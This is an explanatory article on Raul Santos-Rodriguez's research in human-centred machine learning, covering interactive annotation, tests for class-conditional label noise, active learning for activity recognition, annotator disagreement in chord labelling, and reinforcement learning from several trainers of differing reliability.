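# Raul Santos-Rodriguez's research on human-centred and interactive machine learning

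## What is Santos-Rodriguez's programme on humans in machine learning?

Raul Santos-Rodriguez is Professor of Data Science and Intelligent Systems at the University of Bristol. Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. People prepare those examples but usually have no further role once training starts. Santos-Rodriguez studies how a system can make better use of what these people know, and whether they can see what effect their contributions had.

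Santos-Rodriguez took a master's degree and a doctorate at Carlos III University in Madrid, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Raul Santos-Rodriguez* page. An older biography, HDR UK's *Raul Santos-Rodriguez*, also lists a period in industry and a post at the University of Valencia. At Bristol, Santos-Rodriguez belongs to the Intelligent Systems Laboratory and in 2025 also became academic co-director of the Bristol Digital Futures Institute, which supports research across the university's faculties. The other co-director is Daniel Neyland, a social scientist, according to the University of Bristol's *BDFI Operations team* page. The work on people is only one strand of Santos-Rodriguez's research. Two of the current grants Santos-Rodriguez leads are for estimating greenhouse-gas emissions, and music is a long-standing interest.

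### The basic terms, through one example

An *annotation* is any information a person attaches to data or to a system's behaviour so that the system can learn from it. The simplest kind is a *label*, such as a hospital doctor's mark on an old patient record showing whether the patient got worse the next day. The doctor might also want to write "fairly sure", or circle the blood-pressure reading that decided the answer. Those would be annotations too, but a program built to accept only a yes or a no cannot record them.

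Each record has measurements x and a label y, which is 1 if the patient got worse and 0 if not. A *classifier* is a function f that predicts the label from x, usually by estimating a probability, so f(x) = 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance that the patient will get worse. Training adjusts f until its outputs fit the doctor's labels as well as possible. The *decision boundary* is the line where the predicted label changes, normally where f(x) = 0.5. If the doctor mislabelled some records, the classifier may well learn those mistakes too.

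Labelling a thousand records takes a doctor a long time. In *active learning*, the system selects which examples the doctor should label, typically those with the least certain predictions, so the doctor may need to label far fewer.

If the program recommends treatments, it may have no list of right answers to learn from. It can instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It would train in a simulator, because an untrained agent couldn't be allowed to experiment on patients. The doctor can still help by telling the agent whether an action was right or wrong. That judgement is also an annotation, but of the agent's behaviour.

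A system has a *human in the loop* when people keep giving input while it learns or operates, and the system responds to that input. A doctor who labels a thousand records and then gives no further input is not in the loop in this sense.

### What the fellowship promised

In November 2020 UK Research and Innovation, which distributes public research money in Britain, announced fifteen Turing AI Acceleration Fellows, including Santos-Rodriguez, then a senior lecturer. The UK Government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* page describes the awards as five-year grants for mid-career researchers and lists the Bristol project as "Interactive Annotations in AI". The fullest public account of the project's purpose is a University of Bristol press release, *Exceptional Bristol researcher awarded Turing AI Fellowship to deliver world-class AI research*.

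The programme starts from a complaint about the annotations that AI systems learn from. The university wrote that, in general, nobody knows how or when people produced them, or what biases they contain. Santos-Rodriguez likewise said that we already live among systems that depend on "annotations that are not traceable and whose quality is difficult to assess".

Traceability (who labelled a record, when, and under what instructions) is a separate problem from quality (whether the label is right). A hospital could know which doctor labelled each record and still not know how often that doctor was wrong. But a missing history does make quality harder to judge, and the usual accuracy score may not help, because engineers commonly test a classifier on labels from the same source as its training labels. If the doctor always overlooks a certain complication, the test labels omit it too, and a classifier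 that copies the omission is scored as correct.

The university promised that data curators, the people who assemble and look after a dataset, would get protocols for accurately reporting how its annotations were made. AI practitioners would get automatic ways to assess the value of annotations. End users, such as hospital doctors, would be able to give feedback that is both informative and "actionable", meaning that the system can use it.

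An older Bristol project gives an idea of what a curator's report might contain. SPHERE (Sensor Platform for Healthcare in a Residential Environment) ran from 2013 to 2023 on £11.7 million and then a further £3.6 million of public money, according to the University of Bristol's *SPHERE* page. Its engineers built wearable, video and other home sensors to track sleep, eating, housework and other behaviour that bears on long-term illness. They installed the system in more than 100 homes. Santos-Rodriguez co-wrote *A multi-sensor dataset with annotated activities of daily living* (Tonkin, Holmes and colleagues, 2023), a sixteen-author paper from the project that describes recordings made in 2016 in a test home called the SPHERE House.

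A wrist sensor records movement, but a person has to label the activity, such as cooking. *Probabilistic Sensor Fusion for Ambient Assisted Living* (2017) explains how researchers did this in the SPHERE House. Twenty volunteers went about everyday activities, at first following a script, while a head-mounted camera filmed. Twelve trained annotators then used the film to mark where each activity occurred, with an annotation program called ELAN. Outsiders can therefore trace how the labels were made, but their quality is still difficult to assess because the researchers did not release the head-camera film with the data, so nobody outside the project can check a doubtful label against it.

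The promise to practitioners is the vaguest, because the announcement doesn't define an annotation's "value". One natural reading is how much a batch of labels changes a classifier's performance. This can be measured by training the classifier with and without the batch and comparing the two versions on records held back for testing. Value then depends on what else is in the dataset, since the fiftieth near-identical record adds almost nothing. It also depends on having trusted test labels, which makes it depend on the curator's report too. Learning when few labels are trustworthy is a research problem in its own right, and Santos-Rodriguez has worked on it since before the fellowship.

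The promise to end users depends on making their feedback "actionable". If a doctor complains that an alarm always goes off at shift change, a colleague can use that information, but a program that accepts only 0 or 1 cannot. Making use of it requires building a form of annotation that can record the complaint and a training method that can use it.

### Seeing what a contribution did

The most distinctive part of the agenda is its requirement that people be able both to shape how an AI system behaves and to "fully understand and measure the effect of their contribution".

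Active learning alone does not meet this. The system picks a record, the doctor labels it, and the next record appears. This saves the doctor time, but the doctor still only supplies labels and cannot tell whether they improved the classifier, damaged it or made no difference. A doctor who could see the effect could catch a mistake by its consequences, or stop labelling the kind of record that no longer helps.

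"Fully" is a high standard, since even the engineers of a large model would struggle to say what one label did. *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations* (Erskine, Clifford and colleagues, 2024), which the fellowship partly funded, provides a small example. It presents a program that lets a person annotate data, watch the classifier change and annotate again. Santos-Rodriguez is the last of the paper's four authors.

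The task is deliberately easy. The data are points on a plane, in two clearly separate clusters, one for each class. As well as labelling points, the annotator can select one and draw an arrow towards the other class, to show that moving the point that way should change its class. Researchers call an example that has been changed just enough to switch class a *counterfactual*. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had earlier got good results by asking people to rewrite film reviews from positive to negative with as few changes as possible. Erskine and colleagues wanted a method for cases where an expert knows the problem well but nobody can produce more data, so they ask only for the direction of the change.

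The arrow then has to affect training. Let f(x) be the predicted probability of class 1, and let d be an arrow drawn from the point x. The slope of f along the arrow is d · ∇f(x). If x belongs to class 1, the probability should fall along the arrow, so the slope should be negative; if x belongs to class 0, it should be positive. Let s be the sign of the slope, −1 or +1. The penalty for each arrow is

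|(2y − 1)s + 1|

which is 0 when the classifier agrees with the arrow and 2 when it does not. (The paper defines f as the probability of class 0, but with the usual 0-and-1 labels the formula only gives the intended values if f is the probability of class 1.) Training works by following slopes, and the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so the researchers replace it with a steep smooth curve, tanh(20 d · ∇f(x)). The average penalty joins the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small.

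An arrow constrains the classifier only at the arrow's starting point. It specifies which way the probability should move there, but not how far away the boundary is. This is still more information than a label gives, and the classifier in the paper's illustration has only nine labelled points to learn from.

The annotator sees the decision boundary shift on screen as training runs, next to a graph of accuracy. They can pause training, add arrows where the classifier is going wrong, resume, and compare the result with a saved run that had no arrows. For this toy problem, that comes close to the announcement's goal, because the moving boundary helps a person understand the effect of the arrows and the comparison between runs measures it.

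The screen also shows the test points, which are meant to provide an independent check, and the accuracy graph is for those same points. An annotator who sees a test point on the wrong side of the boundary and draws an arrow to fix it is using test data for training, so the score will overstate how much the arrows help. A third set of points, hidden from the annotator, would solve this.

The harder problem is scaling the interface to data with many dimensions. A patient record may hold dozens of measurements, and a flat picture cannot show a boundary in that many dimensions. Erskine and colleagues applied the training method to film reviews, but they calculated the directions from pairs of original and rewritten reviews instead of having people draw arrows. To bring the interface back, they suggest reducing the data to two dimensions or using active learning to select the reviews that the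 classifier gets most badly wrong. The paper is a demonstration and does not test how well annotators work with the interface.

### Making the system do the adapting

According to the announcement, the fellowship would work with clinicians from the intensive care unit at University Hospitals Bristol and Weston to create decision-support tools based on rich annotations that reflect what clinicians need and know. The university wrote that clinicians currently adjust to the way AI systems work, and the project aimed to make the systems adjust to clinicians instead. This is a commitment to *co-design*, in which the intended users help decide what a system does and how it looks. Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues later interviewed intensive-care staff about their requirements.

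Erskine and colleagues point out that another form of annotation could replace the arrows, provided that someone supplies a loss function that can interpret it. The reversal therefore makes work for engineers, who have to turn each new form of annotation that clinicians ask for into mathematics. It seems right to give engineers this work, since clinicians' time is scarcer on a ward. Richer annotations may also make it harder to check whether two doctors gave the same answer, which is easy with plain labels.

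### The setting, and the public record

The fellowship ran from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *8032 EPSRC Turing AI Fellowship* record. Bristol also has a doctoral training centre in Interactive AI with similar aims, which recruited students from 2019 to 2023 and whose last cohort is due to graduate in July 2027. The centre's objectives, listed on the university's *About the Centre* page, include a "human-in-the-loop" ethos, with technology designed for and with the people who will use it. Santos-Rodriguez is one of ten academics listed under the centre on the Bristol AI groups' *Research Groups* page. The centre and the company Thales Training & Simulation helped pay for Jonathan Erskine's doctorate, so the arrow interface came out of both the fellowship and the centre.

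TORUS, a successor of sorts to SPHERE, is a project on measuring symptoms objectively in the real world. It runs until September 2028, and Santos-Rodriguez is a co-investigator.

When Santos-Rodriguez joined the Digital Futures Institute in 2025, the University of Bristol's *BDFI welcomes two new engineering academics* described the research in much the same terms as five years before, as tools for people to interact with AI systems and shape their behaviour. Apart from short notices like this, the public record is mainly technical papers. The University of Bristol research profile lists articles, grants, datasets, prizes and one event, a workshop on machine-learning transparency that Santos-Rodriguez organised with three colleagues in September 2020. Talks or interviews about the research agenda are hard to find, as are reports from the funder on what the fellowship achieved. The university's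 record of the award has no abstract or list of results, so the papers are the main evidence of how far the programme got.

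## How can a system learn from labels that are scarce, incomplete or wrong?

A doctor labelling medical records may get a label wrong, skip a hard record, hesitate between two diagnoses or disagree with a colleague. Researchers have built learning methods for each of these problems, often under different names, so it is hard to tell which method suits a given dataset. *The Weak Supervision Landscape* (Poyiadzi, Bacaicoa-Barber and colleagues, 2022) gives a common description of these problems, calling a label *weak* if it may be wrong, missing, uncertain or spread over several candidate classes. The fellowship helped fund two of the six authors, Rafael Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez.

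### A common description for imperfect labels

The framework consists of the true labels, the labels that annotators may give, and the "weakening process" that turns the first into the second. A curator describes a dataset by answering nine questions. Two are about the true labels: how many classes there are, and whether an item can belong to more than one. Four are about the annotators: how many there are, and whether they may skip an item, name several candidate classes, or give a degree of belief such as "70% confident". The last three are about the weakening process: whether annotators label items singly or in groups, whether errors are more common for some classes, and whether they are more common for some items.

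The weakening process is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose doctors miss 30% of the patients who got worse and wrongly mark 10% of those who did not. The *mixing matrix* gives the probability of each recorded label for each true one:

| | Patient got worse | Patient did not get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as worse | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Recorded as not worse | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Each column adds up to 1 because every patient gets some label. The two error rates differ here, so the noise is *class-conditional*. If they were equal, it would be uniform.

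Someone who knows the matrix can undo its average effect. If 200 of 1,000 patients got worse, the doctors will record about 0.7 × 200 + 0.1 × 800 = 220 of them as worse, and applying the inverse of the matrix to the recorded totals gives 200 again. Engineers can correct the training loss in the same way, so that on average the classifier learns what it would have learned from true labels. The correction doesn't identify which 80 of the 220 records are false alarms.

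The annotators' other freedoms change the size or number of the matrices. If they may skip items, the matrix gets a third row for "no answer". Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of medical records that list only known diseases. A listing is reliable, but an unlisted disease may be absent or undiagnosed. The records never mark a disease as absent, so the row for "negative" contains only zeros. If doctors have diagnosed 70% of the people who have a disease, the column for those people has 0.7 for "listed" and 0.3 for "no answer", and the column for everyone else has 0 and 1.

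The matrix grows much faster when a label can include several candidate classes, because each combination needs its own row. A doctor who may circle one to five of six possible diagnoses has 62 possible answers, compared with 6 for a doctor who must choose one. If there are several doctors, each needs a separate matrix, since one may miss a diagnosis that another gives too often.

Degrees of belief are among the nine questions, but they fit the general formula less well. It only allows entries of 0 or 1 in a recorded label, so it can't represent "70% confident". Labels for groups of items, such as "at least one of these is positive", also fall outside the mixing matrix, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't yet have a shared theory for such labels.

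They also wanted to develop the questions into a transparent process for documenting how people annotated a dataset, but left this as future work. It would have been a step towards the traceable annotations promised in the fellowship. The group's 2023 paper on label noise, discussed below, is about checking labels and does not develop this process.

### Testing whether the errors favour one class

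A mixing matrix is useful only to people who know it, and curators rarely do. Estimating one is hard, and so is judging how far to trust the estimate. In *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021) tried the more modest approach of statistically testing whether errors are more frequent for one class than for the other.

This matters because equal error rates do much less harm. Let η be the true probability that a patient with certain measurements got worse. Let α be the share of positives that doctors record as negative, and β the share of negatives that they record as positive. A record can carry a positive label because the patient got worse and the doctor was right, or because the patient did not and the doctor was wrong. The apparent probability of a positive is therefore

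η̃ = (1 − α)η + β(1 − η) = (1 − α − β)η + β

With the error rates from the table, the apparent probability is 0.6η + 0.1, so a patient whose true probability is 0.5 appears to have one of 0.4. A classifier that has learned the apparent probabilities calls a patient positive when 0.6η + 0.1 is above 0.5, which means η is above 0.667. It would classify a patient with a 60% chance of getting worse as negative.

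Now suppose the doctors mislabel 20% of both classes. The apparent probability is 0.6η + 0.2, so 0.5 stays at 0.5 and the decision boundary stays where it was. The errors still squeeze all the probabilities towards the middle, but every patient remains on the correct side. (This holds as long as the shared error rate is below 50% and the training loss is of a suitable kind.)

The test looks for the shift at 0.5. An expert supplies *anchor points*, cases for which both classes are about equally likely, so even the expert could not tell which label is right. Earlier methods relied on cases whose class was certain.

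The practitioner then fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier with a straight decision boundary, to the recorded labels and reads off its estimate at the anchor point. Under equal error rates the estimate should be near 0.5, and the standard theory of logistic regression gives its expected spread. If the estimate is 0.4 and its standard error is 0.03, then

z = (0.4 − 0.5) / 0.03 ≈ −3.3

Under equal error rates, z would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects equal error rates. (The paper's own statement of what to expect under unequal rates contains a slip. It gives the expected estimate first as (1 − α + β)/2 and then as (1 + α − β)/2. Only the first follows from the formula above; the second would give 0.6 here. The verdict is the same either way, because the test treats deviations in both directions alike.)

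The result gives a curator less information than the full matrix would. An estimate of 0.4 means only that the error rates differ by 20 percentage points, so they could be 20% and 0%, or 30% and 10%. A dataset can also pass with many errors if they are evenly spread. When a dataset fails, Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest changing how people label it, using a training method that tolerates noise, or dropping the dataset.

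They tried the test on artificial data, two overlapping clouds of points whose exact anchor points they knew. They varied the number of training examples from 500 to 5,000, the gap between the error rates from 5 to 20 percentage points, and the number of anchor points from 1 to 32. The test detected unequal error rates more often as each of these increased. With exact anchor points, false alarms occurred at the intended rate. When the true probability at an anchor could differ from one half by up to 0.05 or 0.10, false alarms became more common, though using more anchors reduced them.

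In the earlier example, if an anchor's true probability could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, that uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.058, nearly twice the standard error of 0.03. Combining the two gives 0.065, which shrinks z from −3.3 to −1.5, and the result is no longer significant. Averaging over sixteen such anchors cuts the added uncertainty to about 0.014 and brings z back to roughly −3.

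So the test needs a good supply of anchor points, which Poyiadzi and colleagues admit may be hard to find. It can also fail if the expert who chooses them shares the annotators' bias. Suppose the doctors who under-report deterioration also choose the anchors. Patients who seem fifty-fifty to them might have a true probability of 0.667, which by the formula above gives an apparent probability of exactly 0.5, so the test would not detect the bias. The safest source of anchors is someone who did not do the labelling, or something other than a person's judgement.

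Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood*, found anchors of the second sort. Their main aim was to avoid the 2021 test's assumption that logistic regression describes the data correctly, which it often doesn't. Their test replaces the single straight boundary with many local fits, each giving most weight to nearby examples.

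To compare the tests, the researchers placed four clusters at the corners of a square and put opposite corners in the same class, so that no straight line could separate the classes. The old test still worked because the layout was symmetric. When they moved the clusters to break the symmetry, the old test rejected clean labels as well as noisy ones, and adding data made this error worse. The new test did not have this problem, but its local fits need more data and introduce a bias that the researchers chose not to correct.

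They then applied the new test to data from a real two-storey house. A technician spent less than half an hour carrying two wearable sensors through every room and logging each location in an app, while four receivers recorded the sensors' signal strength. The classifier had to tell the two floors apart. The stairs lie between the floors, so readings taken there served as anchor points, and nobody had to judge a probability.

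When the stair readings were left out of the training data, the test found no sign of unequal errors. When they were included and the stairs were counted as part of one floor, the test rejected equal error rates once there were enough anchors. Yang and colleagues concluded that assigning the stairs to a floor had introduced label noise. That is useful for a curator to know, but it is limited evidence that the test catches annotators' mistakes, since the researchers expected none in this dataset and planted none. They also took the result without the stairs to mean that the data had no class-conditional noise, which is too strong, because a test can fail to reject for lack of data. The hope expressed in the 2021 paper was to try the method on difficult diagnoses, with clinicians choosing the anchors, which is a much harder case than the house.

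### Choosing what to ask

Both tests start from an already labelled dataset. In home monitoring there may be hardly any labels, because labelling activities takes a long time and residents may not want to be watched. Haixia Bi led two active learning studies of this problem with Santos-Rodriguez and other Bristol colleagues.

*Human Activity Recognition Based on Dynamic Active Learning* (2020) combines three criteria for choosing which sensor recordings a person should label. *Uncertainty* favours recordings that the classifier labels with low confidence. *Diversity* avoids requests for labels on ten nearly identical moments of washing up. *Representativeness* favours recordings that resemble many others over a sensor glitch, which might be hard to classify but would do little to improve the classifier.

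Most active learning also assumes a fixed list of classes, but people at home do things that aren't on the list. The method therefore looks for new activities too, and adds them to the training set as it finds them. On two synthetic and two benchmark datasets, it improved recognition with considerably fewer labels.

The second study, *An active semi-supervised deep learning model for human activity recognition* (Bi, Perello-Nieto and colleagues, 2023), also uses the recordings that nobody labels. It selects examples for labelling by uncertainty alone, measured as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. A recording with probabilities of 0.45 for cooking and 0.44 for washing up has a gap of 0.01, so the system would select it early. Entropy, a more common measure, takes all the classes into account, so many unlikely activities can distort it.

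For the unlabelled recordings, the method averages the network's predictions over successive rounds of training and penalises differences between its current predictions and that average. It uses the average because a single round's predictions can be erratic, and training on them directly would reinforce their errors.

Bi and colleagues tested this on three public datasets with few labels. They report macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every activity equally and falls when the classifier misses an activity or reports one that did not happen. The scores were 0.91 on UCIHAR, 0.76 on PAMAP2 and 0.45 on USCHAD. The method outperformed many other deep-learning models, and both the active selection and the unlabelled data contributed. However, the USCHAD score is too low to rely on for monitoring a person's health.

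Experiments like these also slightly overstate how well active learning works. When the system requests a label, it receives the one already stored in the dataset, so the simulated annotator never hesitates or gets tired. A real annotator would be labelling the hardest cases. If cooking and washing up are equally likely given the sensor data, the recording is an anchor point in the sense used in the noise tests, and someone with only that data could do no better than chance. The annotator needs to know more than the sensors record, as the people who labelled the SPHERE House films did.

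Active learning would not supply the noise tests with suitable anchor points, because it selects cases where the classifier's probability, rather than the true probability, is near 0.5. With the doctors' lopsided errors, those patients have a true probability of 0.667, so the test would miss the problem for the same reason as before.

### When annotators disagree and nobody is wrong

All of these methods assume that each item has a true label, even if nobody recorded it. That assumption is mostly reasonable when the label is whether a patient got worse. It is less obviously reasonable in music, where Santos-Rodriguez had encountered the problem years earlier.

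Chord-recognition programs label each stretch of a recording with its chord, a group of notes that sound together. Engineers usually score these programs against one reference annotation. Ni, McVicar, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) examined how much that score depends on the annotator in *Understanding Effects of Subjectivity in Measuring Chord Estimation Accuracy*. Five musicians annotated the same 20 songs by The Beatles and Queen and disagreed on roughly 10% of the chords, according to a summary by Koops, de Haas and colleagues (2019) in *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music*. Ni and colleagues found that this disagreement affected different types of program differently, so the choice of annotator could change which program looks best. They thought the lesson applied to other fields that score systems against human annotations.

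Ten per cent may be too low. Koops and colleagues had four experts annotate the chords in 50 popular songs. On average, the experts' labels overlapped by only 73% when reduced to major and minor chords, and by 54% at their most detailed. The best programs agreed with their reference annotations about 10% better than the experts agreed with one another, presumably because the programs had learned the habits of particular annotators. In *DECIBEL*, Odekerken, Koops and Volk (2020) attribute a similar claim about overfitting to the 2013 paper.

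Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the chord, though some may be carelessness. For example, many online transcriptions label the famous opening chord of "A Hard Day's Night" as G7sus4. George Harrison, who played on the recording, described it as an F with a G on top and rejected G7sus4 when another guitarist suggested it. His description left out the bass note, for which he referred people to Paul McCartney.

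The weak-supervision framework has trouble representing legitimate disagreement between annotators. The framework paper cites the 2013 study as an example of several annotators, each with a separate mixing matrix. But a mixing matrix gives the probability of a recorded label *given the true one*, so if two musicians hear different chords, at least one of them must be wrong. Letting an item belong to several classes doesn't quite solve the problem either, because the chord would then be both things for everybody, when each musician may hear only one. Someone who knows the subject has to decide first whether a disagreement is a mistake or a legitimate difference, because the mathematics can't determine that. In medicine the answer probably varies with the question. Doctors can check a chart to settle a disagreement about whether a patient's blood pressure fell, but not one about whether the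 patient is ready to leave intensive care.

One response is to tailor labels to each annotator instead of seeking a single answer. Koops, de Haas and colleagues (2018) trained a system to do this for chord labels in *Automatic chord label personalization through deep learning of shared harmonic interval profiles*. This is useful for a guitarist who wants to play along, but it does not help an engineer decide which of two programs is better.

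Poltronieri, Serra and Rocamora (2025) write in *From Discord to Harmony* that definitive solutions to this question "have yet to emerge". They reanalysed the 50 songs and found that when the experts disagreed, they tended to choose closely related chords. For seventh chords, the experts' labels matched only 59% of the time, but their chords scored 0.79 on a measure of shared notes, against 0.25 for randomly generated chords.

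Poltronieri and colleagues then used this in training. They moved some of the probability from the reference note to notes that harmonise with it, instead of treating all other notes as equally wrong. If the reference is C, for example, G gets more credit than C sharp. Accuracy rose modestly, from 64.6% to 66.0% on seventh chords and from 83.4% to 84.0% on the root, the note that a chord is named after. In an older model that they retrained for comparison, accuracy on the root did not improve. The method still starts from a single reference annotation for each song, and softens it using a general theory of which notes go together rather than what other musicians heard.

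## How can an agent learn from several people who are not equally reliable?

A person can help train an agent by judging its actions right or wrong. Earlier methods usually turned these judgements into extra reward, for example +100 for "right" and −100 for "wrong", but an engineer had to find numbers that suited each task. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method called Advise, which uses a judgement as direct evidence about which action is best. Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues have since extended Advise to take judgements from several people and to choose what to ask them.

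### How Advise works

Advise describes a *trainer*, the person who judges the agent's actions, by a single number called the *consistency level*, C, which is the probability that the trainer judges an action correctly. Suppose an agent must either raise a drug dose or leave it alone, and both actions start out equally likely. If a trainer with C = 0.8 says that raising it is right, the odds in favour of raising it become 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1. A second "right" multiplies the odds by four again, and a "wrong" divides them by four.

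In general, let Δ(s, a) be the number of times the trainer has called action a right in situation s, minus the number of times they have called it wrong. The judgements then give a policy of their own:

π_F(a | s) ∝ (C / (1 − C))^Δ(s, a)

The symbol ∝ means that the values still need scaling to add up to 1. The agent also learns a policy π_R from rewards. Advise multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action, then scales the results. A judgement therefore changes the agent's behaviour a lot when π_R gives the actions similar probabilities, but only a little when π_R already makes one action far more likely than the rest.

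Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored performance so that 0 is the agent's result without feedback and 1 is the best possible. When the trainer judged every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man, against 0.58 for the best method that converts judgements into rewards. When C was 0.8 and the trainer judged only half the actions, one of those methods beat Advise on Pac-Man by 0.25 to 0.13, but Advise still came first on Frogger.

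Advise learns from only one trainer and requires the value of C in advance. When Griffith and colleagues set C to 0.55 although its true value was 0.8, the feedback made almost no difference, because 0.55 is close to 0.5, the value at which a judgement leaves the odds unchanged. Setting C too high, at 1.0, sped up learning in these two games, but they warned that it could produce a bad policy when feedback is rare. They named estimating C during learning as a main goal for future work.

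### Adding trainers and estimating their reliability

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, removed both restrictions. Once each trainer has a C, combining them is easy, because their evidence multiplies. Here three trainers disagree about raising the dose:

| Trainer's C | Judgement | Effect on the odds |
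|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | × 9 |
| 0.6 | wrong | × 0.667 |
| 0.2 | wrong | × 4 |

The product is 24, so the probability that raising the dose is best is 24/25, or 0.96, even though two of the three trainers said it was wrong. An agent that assumed C = 0.8 for all three would get odds of 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, which is a probability of 0.2, and would probably leave the dose alone.

The third trainer's judgement counts in favour of the action they rejected, because they are wrong four times out of five. Reversing their answers gives a trainer who is right four times out of five. The useless trainer is the one with C = 0.5, whose answers are coin flips. (Multiplying also assumes that the trainers' mistakes are independent. If two of them learned the same bad habit on the same ward, the agent counts that habit twice.)

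The difficulty is finding out that a trainer is reliably wrong. Suppose one trainer has judged the same action in the same situation ten times, with two "rights" and eight "wrongs". Either the action is bad and the trainer is correct 80% of the time, or it is good and the trainer is correct 20% of the time. With only two actions available, both explanations fit the judgements equally well. (With more actions there is a further clue, since the method assumes that only one action is best in each situation, and a trainer who approves of three out of four must often be mistaken.)

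The environment's reward can break the tie. Suppose the rewards so far have led the agent to give this action a probability of 0.9. The method starts from C = 0.5, where the judgements carry no weight, and counts each "right" as correct with probability 0.9 and each "wrong" as correct with probability 0.1:

C = (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8) / 10 = 0.26

It then uses the new C to recalculate the probability that the action is best. The eight "wrongs" now count as evidence for the action, so the probability rises to almost 1. The next estimate of C is 0.20, where it settles. Alternating between these two estimates is a standard statistical technique called expectation-maximisation.

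Each estimate covers one action in one situation. The method combines these estimates into a running average for each trainer, giving more weight to situations where the trainer has given more judgements and where the agent has learned larger values for its actions. The size of these values roughly indicates how much the agent has learned, but only if they all start near zero, as Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge.

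They tested the method on Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid. The agent got 500 points for clearing the grid and lost 500 if a ghost caught it. Eight simulated trainers had consistency levels (C) spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, and each judged about a fifth of the actions. The estimates of C converged on the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer or one that received no feedback. In separate runs with a single trainer, a trainer with C = 0.2 helped about as much as one with C = 0.8.

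To create these trainers, the researchers trained another agent until it always cleared the grid, then reversed its verdicts at random. A trainer with C = 0.8 was therefore as likely to be right about a difficult move as about an obvious one. Real people's mistakes tend to cluster. A doctor who misunderstands one kind of case may give the same wrong answer every time it comes up, and five such answers from somebody with C = 0.8 would multiply the odds of the bad action by 4⁵, or 1,024. Yamagata and colleagues suggested estimating C separately for different groups of situations, which would help to detect a trainer who is unreliable only in some of them, but the 2025 version still uses a single C for each trainer.

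### When the reward is wrong

C is meant to measure how often a trainer is correct, but in practice it measures how often the trainer agrees with the reward. This is harmless in Pac-Man, where the aim is to score points. In medicine an engineer has to write the reward, and may leave something out. If a reward counted only blood sugar, and an experienced nurse kept objecting to doses that would be hard to fit around a patient's working day, the nurse's estimated C would fall. If it fell below 0.5, the agent would treat each objection as a recommendation of the dose.

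Yamagata and colleagues partly anticipated this. They proposed showing the estimates to whoever manages the system, who could then check whether the trainer or the reward was the problem. The manager might retrain or replace an unreliable trainer, or redesign the reward to match what the trainers say. This is close to the fellowship's aim of letting people measure the effect of their contribution, although here the manager sees the measurement, and the trainer learns of it only if the manager passes it on. The paper does not test whether a manager could tell the two cases apart. To do so, the manager would need more than a low estimate and would have to look at the disputed actions and ask the trainer about them.

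### Choosing which actions to ask about

Because trainers have limited time, *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) adds active learning, which the group had already used for activity recognition.

The 2025 method uses *variational inference* to replace the single estimate of C with a probability distribution. It alternates between updating beliefs about each trainer's C and beliefs about which action is best in each situation. It first estimates how many of each trainer's judgements were correct, based on the current beliefs about actions. It then uses the updated beliefs about trainers to reweigh the actions, starting from the policy that the agent learned from rewards. These two steps repeat until the beliefs stop changing. The beliefs about actions draw on all the trainers' judgements, so one trainer's answers help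 to assess another's. In the 2021 method, each trainer's C depended only on that trainer's judgements and the agent's own experience.

A distribution also lets an engineer build in an initial belief about how reliable the trainers are. In the experiments, each trainer started as if they had already given 100 judgements and got 90 right. This overrates bad trainers at first. Even if the agent could tell which judgements were correct, a trainer with C = 0.3 would have to give 200 judgements before the estimate fell to 0.5, because (90 + 60) / (100 + 200) = 0.5. Until then, the agent would follow advice that it should reverse.

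After each episode (a complete run through the task), the agent reviews its actions and requests feedback on those whose optimality is most uncertain. For each action, it calculates the probability p that the action was the best available, using the trainers' judgements and its own estimates of the action's value. It treats these estimates as more precise the more often it has tried the action.

The usual measure of uncertainty, Shannon entropy, is unsuitable here. For a yes-or-no question it is highest at p = 0.5. But with four actions, an agent that knows nothing gives each a probability of 0.25, and p = 0.5 means that it already has some reason to favour one. Erskine and colleagues therefore shrink the probability of "not this action" by dividing it among the N − 1 alternatives:

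p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) / (N − 1))

They then take the ordinary entropy of p′, and call this measure one-vs-all entropy. With four actions, a p of 0.25 becomes a p′ of 0.5, which has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, and a p of 0.5 becomes 0.75, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Taking the entropy of p itself would have swapped these two values, so the agent would have asked first about the action it knew more about.

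### What the simulations found

Erskine and colleagues first checked the estimates of C on Pac-Man without choosing queries. An agent that assumed C = 0.8 did badly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while an agent that estimated C did well at every level. The best result came from the agent that assumed 0.8 when 0.8 was correct. If an engineer can measure the trainers' reliability beforehand, perhaps with test questions, that is better than leaving the agent to estimate it.

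They then compared three agents on several small grid-based games, with four simulated trainers whose consistency levels were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. One agent got no feedback, one requested feedback on randomly chosen actions, and one used the entropy measure. The scores are areas under the learning curve, so a higher score means faster learning. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | No feedback | Random queries | Chosen queries |
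|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, several routes | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
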